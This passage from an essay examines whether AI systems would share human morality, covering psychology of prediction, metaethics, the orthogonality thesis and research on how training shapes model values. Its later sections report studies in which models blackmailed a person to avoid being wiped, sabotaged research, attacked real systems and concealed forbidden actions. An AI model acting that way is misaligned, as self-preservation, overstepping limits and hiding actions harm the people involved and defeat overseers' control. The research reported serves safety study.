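People's mistakes in predicting each other suggest that they use themselves as a model. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

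Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that the students' reasoning might be quite sensible. Suppose a student has no idea what share of students would agree, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If s out of n students then agree, the best estimate of the share is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

A student's own decision is a sample of one, so someone who agrees should estimate that (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, of the group would agree, and someone who refuses should estimate (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. The students' actual guesses were close to these figures. The calculation assumes that the student is a typical member of the group, so a person's own choice is poor evidence about a group they don't belong to.

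Many researchers now think that people predict each other by combining simulation with theory. If Anyone Builds It illustrates how simulation can go wrong with the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. It suggests that the illustrators imagined themselves in the alien's place without setting aside their own tastes. The illustrators may also have chosen such scenes to sell magazines.

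### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict others without imagining oneself in their place. In principle, someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but either would take far too long. It is easier to treat the computer as a rational player, which should want to win and know where the pieces are, and to expect the move that best serves that goal. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works as long as the system acts sensibly on its goals and information, even if it feels nothing about winning.

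In his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, Garry Kasparov misjudged which moves the computer could find but was helped by understanding its priorities. In the opening game it sacrificed a pawn in what he considered "a wonderful and extremely human move", which he had thought no computer would make. He lost that game but won the match. Kasparov, whom *If Anyone Builds It* quotes at length, attributed his later success partly to working out the machine's priorities and then denying it any concrete goal to calculate towards. He lost the rematch a year later.

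The intentional stance is least informative when many actions would serve the same goal. To predict which one a person will take, an observer needs some idea of which ones the person will consider.

### Which actions seem possible

In an essay for Aeon, the psychologist and philosopher Phillips (2017) gave the example of Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. Josh could hail a taxi, sneak onto public transport or offer somebody his car in exchange for a lift. Taking a taxi and not paying would also work well, Phillips wrote, but most people would never think of it. Their own honesty does not fully explain this because, Phillips argued, they would probably also overlook the option when considering what a stranger might do.

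In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested whether people treat such actions as impossible until they stop to think. Online participants read short stories like Josh's and judged whether various actions were possible. The 144 actions were ordinary, improbable, immoral, irrational or physically impossible, such as teleporting to the airport. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the rest could take as long as they liked.

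Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, reports that participants who had time to reflect rarely called an immoral or irrational action impossible, while those in a hurry did so almost 40 per cent of the time. Time pressure made no real difference to judgements of ordinary actions. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that the error is practical because it saves people from spending time on actions they shouldn't take anyway.

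Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the experiment in a preregistered study. They asked about actions such as killing a person or torturing a child, and found that the effect depended on how immoral the action was. A wartime setting, where the rules about killing differ, did not change what seemed possible in the way they had predicted. Young children show a stronger version of the effect. In earlier studies, three- to five-year-olds said stealing was impossible without magic about as often as they said this of breaking the laws of physics.

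The hurried adults may not have believed the actions were impossible. English speakers also say "you can't do that" about things that are forbidden, and someone with only a second to answer may not separate the two meanings. A follow-up, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, makes this explanation harder to rule out. In one of its stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Participants judged whether it would be acceptable for her to do various things, such as lie about the cake or discover a nut-free one in the house.

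Under time pressure, people were more likely to say that improbable and even physically impossible actions were not permissible, including actions that aren't wrong, such as finding a cake. Their answers to different moral questions about immoral actions, such as whether someone should do something and whether it would be acceptable, also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.83 when they answered quickly and 0.23 when they answered slowly. Hurried people may have only a rough sense of which actions are worth considering, and use it to answer whatever moral question they get. If so, when they predict what others will do, they would overlook the remaining actions much as if they believed them impossible.

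### What people think of unprompted

Other researchers have asked people to come up with actions themselves, rather than supplying the actions as in those experiments. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 flubbers had spent on it in a week, along with a grade for how healthy each amount was. Some participants learned that flubbing was good for them and others that too much was dangerous. They then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind.

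The number averaged 60 when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was not, although the amounts they had seen were the same. Participants' estimates of the average were much closer together, at 49 and 41. The best explanation of the answers was roughly

chance of coming to mind ∝ how common it is × how good it is

The formula multiplies how common an amount is by how good it is, so an amount that is twice as common as another but only a quarter as good should come to mind half as often. An option that is either very rare or very bad should hardly ever come to mind. If people added the two instead, a very common amount would come to mind often however bad it was. "Good" meant healthy in this experiment, so applying the formula to moral goodness is an extrapolation, though it agrees with Phillips and Cushman's results. The formula may also be too simple. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?*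 (2023) reported newer research by Tracey Mills suggesting that what comes to mind depends on more than how common or valued something is.

*Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) explains why such a filter would be useful. People cannot work out the consequences of every possible action, so they first think, out of habit, of a few that have generally turned out well. They then compare these in light of the situation, so even careful deliberation will miss the best action if habit never brought it to mind.

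Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) studied less artificial decisions in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*. They gave 477 people problems such as how to get an expensive medicine for a sick partner, and each participant listed six or eight possible actions. Later suggestions varied more from person to person than earlier ones, and participants rated them worse. These trends are averages, and individuals can depart from them. One participant, asked about a friend whose arm was trapped in a crevice, gave cutting off the arm as the first suggestion and asking friends for help as the fourth.

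Someone who predicts another person by asking "what would I do?" will therefore tend to foresee that person's first ideas better than their later ones. Few people come up with many later ideas anyway. In *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (2025), Dracheva and Phillips gave 134 people three minutes per problem and paid a bonus for every option after the seventh, but participants typically produced only seven to ten options.

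The options people think of also reflect their character. According to *Risk preferences in option generation*, people who like taking risks come up with riskier plans, so a cautious person relying only on their own ideas may underestimate what a reckless person will try. People can partly correct for such differences. In four studies, *Inverse option generation* found that people treat an unusual suggestion as a clue to what someone values. If a friend planning dinner for vegetarians mentions penne alfredo, others may infer that the friend is especially fond of it. Simulation alone would not explain this inference, because it involves theorising about how another person comes up with options.

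### The tribe and the beetles

Nine years before Phillips and Cushman's experiment, Yudkowsky described a similar filter in an essay available on Read the Sequences. He imagines a tribe that expects a shortage. A member might propose that each couple have only one child, but no one would think to propose that couples have as many children as they can and then eat each other's, especially the girls. Nor would anyone think to propose that everybody chew off their own toes.

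But the plan is bad only by human standards. If some animals in a population carry genes for restraint while others breed freely and eat their rivals' young, the second set of genes will quickly replace the first. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists who expected restraint unknowingly got the idea from their own preferences, then invented reasons why selection should favour it.

Yudkowsky gave no direct evidence of what the biologists were thinking. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards popularised group selection as an explanation in 1962. According to the encyclopedia article *Group selection*, naturalists largely took it for granted at the time. Konrad Lorenz, for example, habitually explained behaviour as serving the good of the species. A biologist could have made the same mistake by applying a bad theory that their colleagues accepted.

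Wade's 1976 account of the experiment is also more complicated than the essay's. Every 37 days he counted the adults in many small populations of flour beetles. In one treatment he started new populations from those with the fewest adults, in another from those with the most, and in a control he let each population start its own successor. Selecting for low or high numbers had a large effect within three or four generations. Wade attributed the differences partly to cannibalism, but also to changes in fecundity, development time and body weight. In his summary, he does not single out female larvae as victims of cannibalism.

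Cannibalism was one of several changes. The humane guess was wrong, but a specialist who knew what Wade was counting could have made a good forecast. Entomologists had known for decades that flour beetles eat their own eggs and pupae. Wade was selecting for few adults, so a population could succeed either by laying fewer eggs or by eating its young.

Yudkowsky called the conditions for group selection nearly impossible, but some biologists disagree. According to a University of Utah lecture, most biologists doubt that group selection is important in nature, but it was stronger in flour beetles than mathematical models had predicted. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that group selection had worked in every one.

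One reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that people facing shortages had often chosen cruel solutions, including enslaving their neighbours and killing the slaves' children. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that such a plan would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists, not that no human would think of it. People often mistake the values of their own society for those of humanity, and when they do, their intuitions can fail to predict even other humans.

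### Predicting those who are different

People do not always assume that others will behave well. In several of the nine experiments in *Promiscuous condemnation*, participants read sentences with a meaningless verb, such as "John pelled", and often judged the action immoral. This fits the research on options, because suspecting wrongdoing after something has happened is easier than thinking of a particular wrong beforehand. In *The impossibility of immorality* (Medical Xpress, 2017), Cushman and Phillips suggested that people switch between two ways of thinking. One leaves out immoral actions and guides their own choices and their expectations of those close to them. The other lets them consider how people might harm them.

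People also predict creatures and organisations that are not much like them. In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger note that people can represent the minds of newborn babies, pets and even wild animals they rarely meet, and propose that observers infer from behaviour what kind of mind they are dealing with. A dog owner who feels no urge to chase a squirrel still knows that the dog will. A borrower who stops paying the mortgage expects the bank to take the house, even if every employee would feel sorry about it. The borrower can reason from the bank's rules and financial interest.

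So premise 2 is too strong if it means that prediction usually requires shared values. Similarity matters most when someone has to guess quickly, knows little about the other party and must think of the possible actions without help. Experience and knowledge of goals can replace it, but they also have limits. The dog owner has seen many dogs chase squirrels, but would have much less idea what a dog would do if it could open doors and order food by telephone.

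## Whether a mind with a different history would reach the same morality

Culture and argument can change people's moral intuitions, so a mind without humanity's ancestry might still reason its way to the same morality. According to Premise 3, it would not. The answer depends on whether moral truths exist for such a mind to find and whether finding them would change its behaviour.

### Darwin's bees

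In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, sympathise with its companions and help them. With a good memory, it would regret the times when a brief impulse such as hunger had overcome these more lasting instincts. Once the animals had language, the group could tell each member how to behave, and habit would strengthen obedience.

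Darwin thought that consciences formed under different conditions could approve of different acts. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely want a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin replied in a later edition that he doubted it, since many human societies had killed baby girls.

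If Darwin was right about how consciences arise, his bee example shows that animals with a conscience can differ in what they condemn. But it is only a thought experiment, and it leaves Sidgwick's question open, because a bee that reflected for long enough might conclude that killing her brothers was wrong. The example also concerns only social animals. Darwin gave no reason to expect a conscience in a mind without social instincts, however intelligent, and an AI system might be such a mind.

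### Street's dilemma

If bees had a conscience, they would presumably feel as sure of their duties as people do of theirs. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used the influence of evolution on human values to argue against realism, the view that some truths about what is good or right do not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those people would have after reflection.

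1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent truths that realists believe in, or it has none.
3. If it has none, most human value judgements are probably false.
4. If it has one, natural selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths.
5. Biology offers a better explanation of human values, in which the truths play no part.

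Street concluded that realists must choose between extreme scepticism and bad science, and that it is more reasonable to give up realism.

To support the first premise, Street compared familiar judgements with their opposites. Most people think they have a reason to help someone who has helped them, and hardly anyone thinks they have a reason to harm that person. Creatures who thought they had a reason to harm their helpers would have left few descendants. Street thought that people's ancestors could inherit a simple pull towards certain behaviour, such as grooming a companion who had groomed them, rather than explicit beliefs about returning favours, and that this pull influenced the judgements people later made. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill children they had not fathered, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

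The third premise is that if selection pushed people towards whatever helped them reproduce, and this had nothing to do with moral truth, they could have ended up with true moral beliefs only by luck. A sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat would need similar luck to land there.

Realists might answer that perceiving moral truths helped people survive. Street replied that an animal benefits from noticing a fire because the fire could burn it, whereas an independent moral truth cannot physically harm anyone. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not their moral belief was true. The same kind of explanation covers the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now reject. Realists can hardly say that this tendency evolved because outsiders really do matter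 less.

Alternatively, moral insight could be a by-product of some other ability, just as people can do astrophysics although evolution never selected for it. Street accepted that astrophysics grew out of a more basic ability to understand the physical world. But realists would have to say what the corresponding basic ability in ethics is and how it evolved. She thought that an ability this specialised, like the human eye, could not have arisen by accident.

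Street admitted that her evolutionary story was speculative, and culture clearly explains much of morality too. But she pointed out that her argument does not really depend on evolution. Any good causal explanation of people's values that makes no mention of moral truths raises the same problem. An explanation of how training gave an AI system its values would presumably raise it too.

### Survival as a third factor

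Joshua Schechter argued in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* that evolution only draws attention to a problem realists already had. If moral truths neither cause people's beliefs nor depend on them, it is hard to explain why the beliefs should match the truths.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch (2010) proposed a pre-established harmony between human values and moral truth, like that between two clocks that show the same time without affecting each other because somebody set them both. Enoch explains this harmony through survival, which he assumes is usually good, perhaps because it makes other good things possible. Natural selection gave people values that promote survival, so their values tend to agree with moral truth, even though none of their ancestors perceived it.

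The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) asked whether Enoch's explanation only replaces one coincidence with another, since evolution happens to favour something good. According to the post, Enoch prefers one coincidence to many, and he thinks people's ability to do mathematics also depends on luck. He also doubts that evolution could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction.

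Even if Enoch is right about people, his explanation gives little reason to expect other minds to agree with humans. Hive-bees also evolved to survive and reproduce, so on his account their values should match moral truth about as well as human values do. But Enoch needs only a loose match, and two species could both have one while disagreeing about whether to kill their brothers. If developers trained an AI system for something other than survival, the explanation would not apply to it.

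### Reason as a correction

Reason might correct errors that evolution left in people's moral instincts. Mathematicians have used reason to prove theorems about infinite sets, which were no use to their ancestors. If people can reason their way to moral truths as well, a mind with different instincts might reach the same ones.

As Hauskeller (2015) explains, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argued in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the principle of universal benevolence survives Street's criticism but rational egoism does not. Natural selection readily explains why people favour themselves, but it is much harder to see why selection would lead anyone to think that a stranger's good matters as much as their own.

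This criticism is hard to confine to egoism, however. Evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad, and without a judgement like that a benevolent person would not know what to do for others. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring oneself, it should discredit this judgement too. In an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Roger Crisp (2025) found utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones but argued for a more sceptical position, partly because thinkers disagree.

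Street answered that people can only test some of their values against others, so if evolution distorted all of them, the tests are distorted too. A bee philosopher, for example, might notice that her duty to kill her brothers fits badly with her horror of killing her sisters. She might decide to spare her brothers, or she might decide that only the good of the hive matters and keep killing them because idle males eat its food. Both views are consistent, so she cannot choose between them by logic alone.

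Mathematics has some advantages over morality here. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that the physical world has a mathematical structure, which would explain why creatures living in it developed sound mathematical beliefs. For instance, someone who saw three lions enter a thicket and two leave, and concluded that it was safe, might not live to have children. Mathematicians with conflicting hunches can also often settle the matter with a proof from shared axioms. But Schechter notes that philosophers have raised similar doubts about how people know mathematical and even logical truths. Realists can fairly reply that nobody gives up arithmetic because of these doubts.

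Perhaps the best candidate for a moral truth that any mind could discover is that pain is bad. Street objected that pain is bad only because the creature in pain dislikes it. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, the sensation itself would no longer give him a reason to stop it. A realist can accept this and still hold that pain people dislike is bad, whatever they believe about it. But Street was discussing only whether people have a reason to avoid their own pain. A mind that felt no pain might understand that people hate it without concluding that it should do anything about it.

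### The constructivist conclusion

Street held that things do matter, and that they matter because living things value them. In her view, living things began to value things because those that did so tended to survive. She illustrated this with a form of constructivism, on which a judgement about a person's reasons is true if that person would still accept it after adjusting their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

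Constructivists can therefore say that a broken bone really is bad, because people evolved to think so and the judgement survives when they examine it in light of everything else they value. Constructivists can also say that people make mistakes. On their view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment, but would give up this belief on reflection, is already wrong.

But if the bee philosopher still believed in her duty after full reflection, she would have reason to kill her brothers. Her human critics could fight her, but they would be wrong to say she had overlooked anything. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because the same would hold for a perfectly consistent human torturer. If constructivists of this kind are right, premise 3 is true of any mind whose starting values differ enough from people's.

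### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whose values are correct. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Even a superintelligent agent might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is narrower than what many philosophers call rationality. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. This may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

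Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how easily engineers could give a system a particular goal.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version that excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He began with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that excels at earning whatever reward its designers specify. Nobody could build AIXI, but if it existed, it could design a practical machine to pursue the same reward. Armstrong inferred that such a machine is possible.

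He also imagined an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent system with any goal. That system would query the oracle about each option and choose the one that best served its goal. The pair would be superintelligent and might have a terrible goal. Anyone who denies that this is possible would have to say that nobody could build the oracle or use it in this way.

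Armstrong's third argument was that if all superintelligent systems came to share one morality, even designers who knew this and were determined to prevent it would fail. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong made a good case that intelligence does not guarantee good values. But he said he had not proved the thesis for systems people could build, and his arguments do not show how often bad values would arise. Developers do not choose goals at random, and he expected them to use methods aimed at a small part of the range of possible goals. His survey of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, shows only that clever people's values differ within the human range.

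### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Some philosophers think that sufficiently rational agents would discover moral truths and act on them. Alan Gewirth tried to show in 1978 that every agent is committed to respecting others. He argued that an agent acts for purposes it considers worth pursuing and needs freedom and well-being to pursue them, so it must claim a right to both. He concluded that it must grant all other agents the same right, because it bases its claim only on being an agent. According to Armstrong, the computer scientist András Kornai considered this argument a worthwhile starting point for thinking about the morality of AI.

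The weakest step is probably the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. An AI system that cared only about making paperclips could want to keep its freedom and understand that people want theirs. It might see this as a conflict of interests that it intended to win, without thinking that anyone had a right to anything. If so, it would not contradict itself by taking away people's freedom.

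Even if reason could reveal what is right, the system would also have to care. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with Hume's theory but does not require it. For example, moral beliefs might motivate by themselves but be too weak to overcome a system's other desires. A system might also become highly intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Even if anyone who fully understood moral truths would act on them, Bostrom said, an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand them fully.

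The two steps come apart differently in different theories of what morality is.

| View of morality | Could a mind with very different values reach the same moral truths by reasoning? | Would they move it to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths are independent and outside the reach of science | Perhaps, but realists have to explain how | Realists disagree |
| Moral truths are ordinary facts, for example about what best satisfies people's preferences | Yes, by investigating the facts | Only if it cared about those facts |
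| Every agent is committed to morality, as Gewirth thought | Yes | Yes, if it were fully rational |
| Moral truths depend on each agent's values after reflection | Not unless reflection brought its values close to people's | Usually, because they come from its own values |
| Moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than facts | There are no independent facts to find | Yes, if it shared the attitudes, but reasoning might not produce them |
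| Nothing is really right or wrong | There are none to reach | No |

On most of these views, premise 3 stands because at least one step in the argument against it is doubtful. Gewirth's view would refute it, as would a form of realism on which moral truths are both discoverable and motivating. Philosophers have not settled which view is correct, so it would be unwise to rely on a very intelligent system to discover morality for itself.

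Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argued that even complete moral knowledge would leave an agent with a decision to make. Suppose that one ought to kill one person to save five, but that another standard, "ought-twin", forbids the killing. An agent that knew everything about both standards would still have to decide which to follow. Telling it that it ought to follow the first does not help, because it ought-twin to follow the second.

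Clarke-Doane rejected the objection that asking what to do just means asking what one ought to do. If what to do is a further fact, he argued, that fact will have a twin as well. If it is a commitment to act, then the commitment settles the decision, and the knowledge does not. Most people rarely notice this gap, perhaps because they already care about doing what they ought to do. An AI system might know human morality without being committed to acting on it.

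### Cooperation without a shared history

A different kind of mind might develop something like morality because it had to live with others. Bostrom thought that intelligent aliens from a social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputations. If such aliens met the same partners repeatedly, they would have much the same reasons as people to return favours and punish cheats. They might arrive at fairness and promise-keeping without sharing any ancestors with humans.

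Convergence through the benefits of cooperation is more plausible than convergence through pure reason, because it does not require moral truths or agents who care about them. It could even apply to artificial agents that started out with no social instincts. Bostrom described an agent that loses valuable deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of the bargain. It could make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and let others verify the change. People cannot let others inspect their goals, so such agents might keep promises more reliably than humans.

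But agents that cooperate only for what they gain have no reason to continue once they gain more by stopping. Armstrong makes this point about AI systems that are skilled at cooperation. It matters most when one side is much more powerful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who cheats gets 5 points once and then 1 a round instead of 3. Now suppose that one player is strong enough to take p points a round even without the other's cooperation. If the chance of another round is w, cooperating is at least as good for that player when

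3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + wp/(1 − w)

For p below 5, this simplifies to

w ≥ 2/(5 − p)

Between equals, p is 1 and w must be at least 1/2, as before. If p is 2, w must be at least 2/3. If p is 3, w must be 1, and if p is any higher, the stronger player does better by cheating, however likely the two are to meet again.

In 1751, Hume imagined people living among rational creatures too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Gintis's conjecture about early weapons suggests the reverse case, in which people became more equal because even the strongest man was vulnerable while asleep. An AI system with many copies of itself might not be vulnerable in this way. Copies that shared a single final goal would also have little need to bargain fairly with one another.

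Successful cooperation also does not guarantee kindness to everyone. Darwin observed that social animals extend their sympathy only to members of their own group, and hive-bees cooperate extremely well while killing their brothers. The research on punishment showed that groups can also sustain many different norms, including useless ones. An agent with a different history might therefore keep its word to partners it needed, but people could not infer from this how it would treat those with nothing to offer it.

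## How training on human text and feedback could give an AI moral intuitions

People learn much of their morality from what others say and do, so a system trained on a vast amount of human writing might learn it too. According to Premise 4, training does not do this reliably. Although pretraining isn't designed to teach ethics, a model that learned nothing about morality would be bad at predicting what people write.

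### What predicting text teaches

Suppose a story reads, "Tom found out that his brother had sold their mother's medicine to pay for a holiday. Tom was", and the next word is "furious". During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every fragment that could come next. It then incurs a penalty of

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model with no information about what people resent might give "furious" and "grateful" a probability of 0.4 each, for a penalty of 1.32. A model that gave "furious" 0.8 would have a penalty of only 0.32. Training gradually reduces such penalties.

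Memorising this one sentence would help a model very little with other text. Novels, court reports and advice columns describe betrayal in many ways, so the model will do better if it represents betrayal in general and how people usually react to it.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether they condemn betrayal or approve of it. A gangster's memoirs are likely to show contempt for informers, while a police report is likely to treat them as valuable, and the model has to predict both. Pretraining therefore teaches many moral outlooks, along with clues about who holds which, but it teaches some better than others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated societies.

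### Choosing a character

A model that has only been pretrained will continue a saint's diary or a murderer's confession. Post-training makes it portray one character most of the time. Developers usually train it on sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. Then, in a step called reinforcement learning, they have it write many answers, score them using people's ratings or an automatic judge, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

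A simple way to think about the result is as a mixture of characters. The chance of a particular reply is then

P(reply) = Σ P(character) × P(reply given that character)

where the sum runs over all the characters the model might portray in that situation. Suppose an honest assistant has a weight of 0.9 and lies 1 per cent of the time, while a scheming robot from science fiction has a weight of 0.1 and lies 60 per cent of the time. The chance of a lie is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7 per cent. If an unfamiliar situation resembles the plot of a thriller and the robot's weight rises to 0.4, the chance of a lie rises to about 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a real model contains no explicit list of characters, but something like this shift seems to happen.

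*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates a fictional test in which an AI reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. In tests like this, models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed people. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, concluded that Claude's safety training was mostly to blame because it had consisted largely of chats, with no examples of an AI using tools to act on its own. When the model had to do so, it acted the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story.

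To check this, researchers changed the AI's name in a similar test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, though it misbehaved often even then. Later models still gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" Post-training had evidently taught the model to associate good behaviour with a character, but not to play that character in every context.

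### Reading moral categories inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral categories in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues studied these activations in seven pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which had only gone through pretraining, and a version with post-training. They looked for the five categories of moral foundations theory, which include care and purity.

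For each foundation, the researchers gave the models about 200 short scenarios in which someone violates it. They also used scenarios in which someone only breaks a social convention. They averaged the activations for one foundation and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios. If a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for care and (3, 2) for the comparison scenarios, the difference would be (2, 0). The first number would then tend to be higher when the text is about care, so the researchers could use it to score new texts. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

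The new texts were Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, and for all five foundations, the scores distinguished the relevant posts from the comparison posts. Since the models never saw the labels, they must have picked up something about these categories from pretraining. But the separation was sometimes slight. In the weakest cases, a randomly chosen post about the foundation outscored a comparison post just over 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

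Post-training strengthened the pattern for care in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five patterns in the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the patterns more consistent in the two Llama models. The scores pointed the wrong way in a quarter to a third of the layers before post-training, but in only 3 or 4 per cent afterwards. Yu and colleagues concluded that post-training rewires moral structure that is already there.

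Earlier studies had similar results. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues found that language models arrange actions internally in a way that matches people's sense of right and wrong. In 2025, Behnam Karami and colleagues could read moral foundations from models' activations, especially in the middle layers.

Being able to read a moral category from a model's activations does not show that the model's choices depend on it. A model, like a novelist, needs the idea of betrayal to write either a traitor or a loyal friend. Yu and colleagues therefore added the pattern for a moral foundation to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount they added, and it fell when they subtracted the pattern. This shows that the patterns influence what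 models say about morality, but the experiment did not test whether they influence what models do when lying or cheating would benefit them.

Yu and colleagues also took their results as support for the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than harm alone. That conclusion is less convincing because they chose the five categories in advance and looked for each one. The same method would probably find patterns for Curry's seven forms of cooperation, or for unrelated topics such as cookery and gardening. A second technique, the sparse autoencoder, depended less on the researchers' categories because it splits activations into many narrower features without using predefined categories. In one Llama model, the features closest to care included some that responded to physical suffering and others that responded to emotional distress.

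### Whether moral training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so it matters how well moral training generalizes to new ones. Muehlhauser and Helm tell the story of a neural network that was meant to recognize tanks but learned a coincidental pattern in its examples. Kutasov and colleagues found a somewhat similar problem when they tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people.

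Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced temptations similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour but did nothing wrong. This reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts in which the AI was more likely to explain its ethical reasons for refusing. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement must have come from what it said about its choices.

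Another set of transcripts was less like the tests, because a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. For example, the user might be able to achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set of test-like transcripts 28 times as large. The quality of the advice also mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

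Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the original tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the original tests might have thought both methods had solved the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers were unsure which feature of the stories was responsible, and suggested that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

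Documents about an AI's intended values could matter partly because examples of good behaviour rarely reveal the principle behind them. An assistant that refuses to disclose a patient's records might be protecting the patient or obeying the law, and these motives would lead to different behaviour if the law changed to allow disclosure. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have before training them on examples. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

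OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less successful experiment, in which models were trained on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad documents made a model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, models trained on the good documents behaved much like those trained on the bad ones. OpenAI called these early results and did not rule out that other versions of the method would work.

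OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and it improved on a broad range of tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspected their training data was not good enough to improve those models, which also had less room to improve.

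Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

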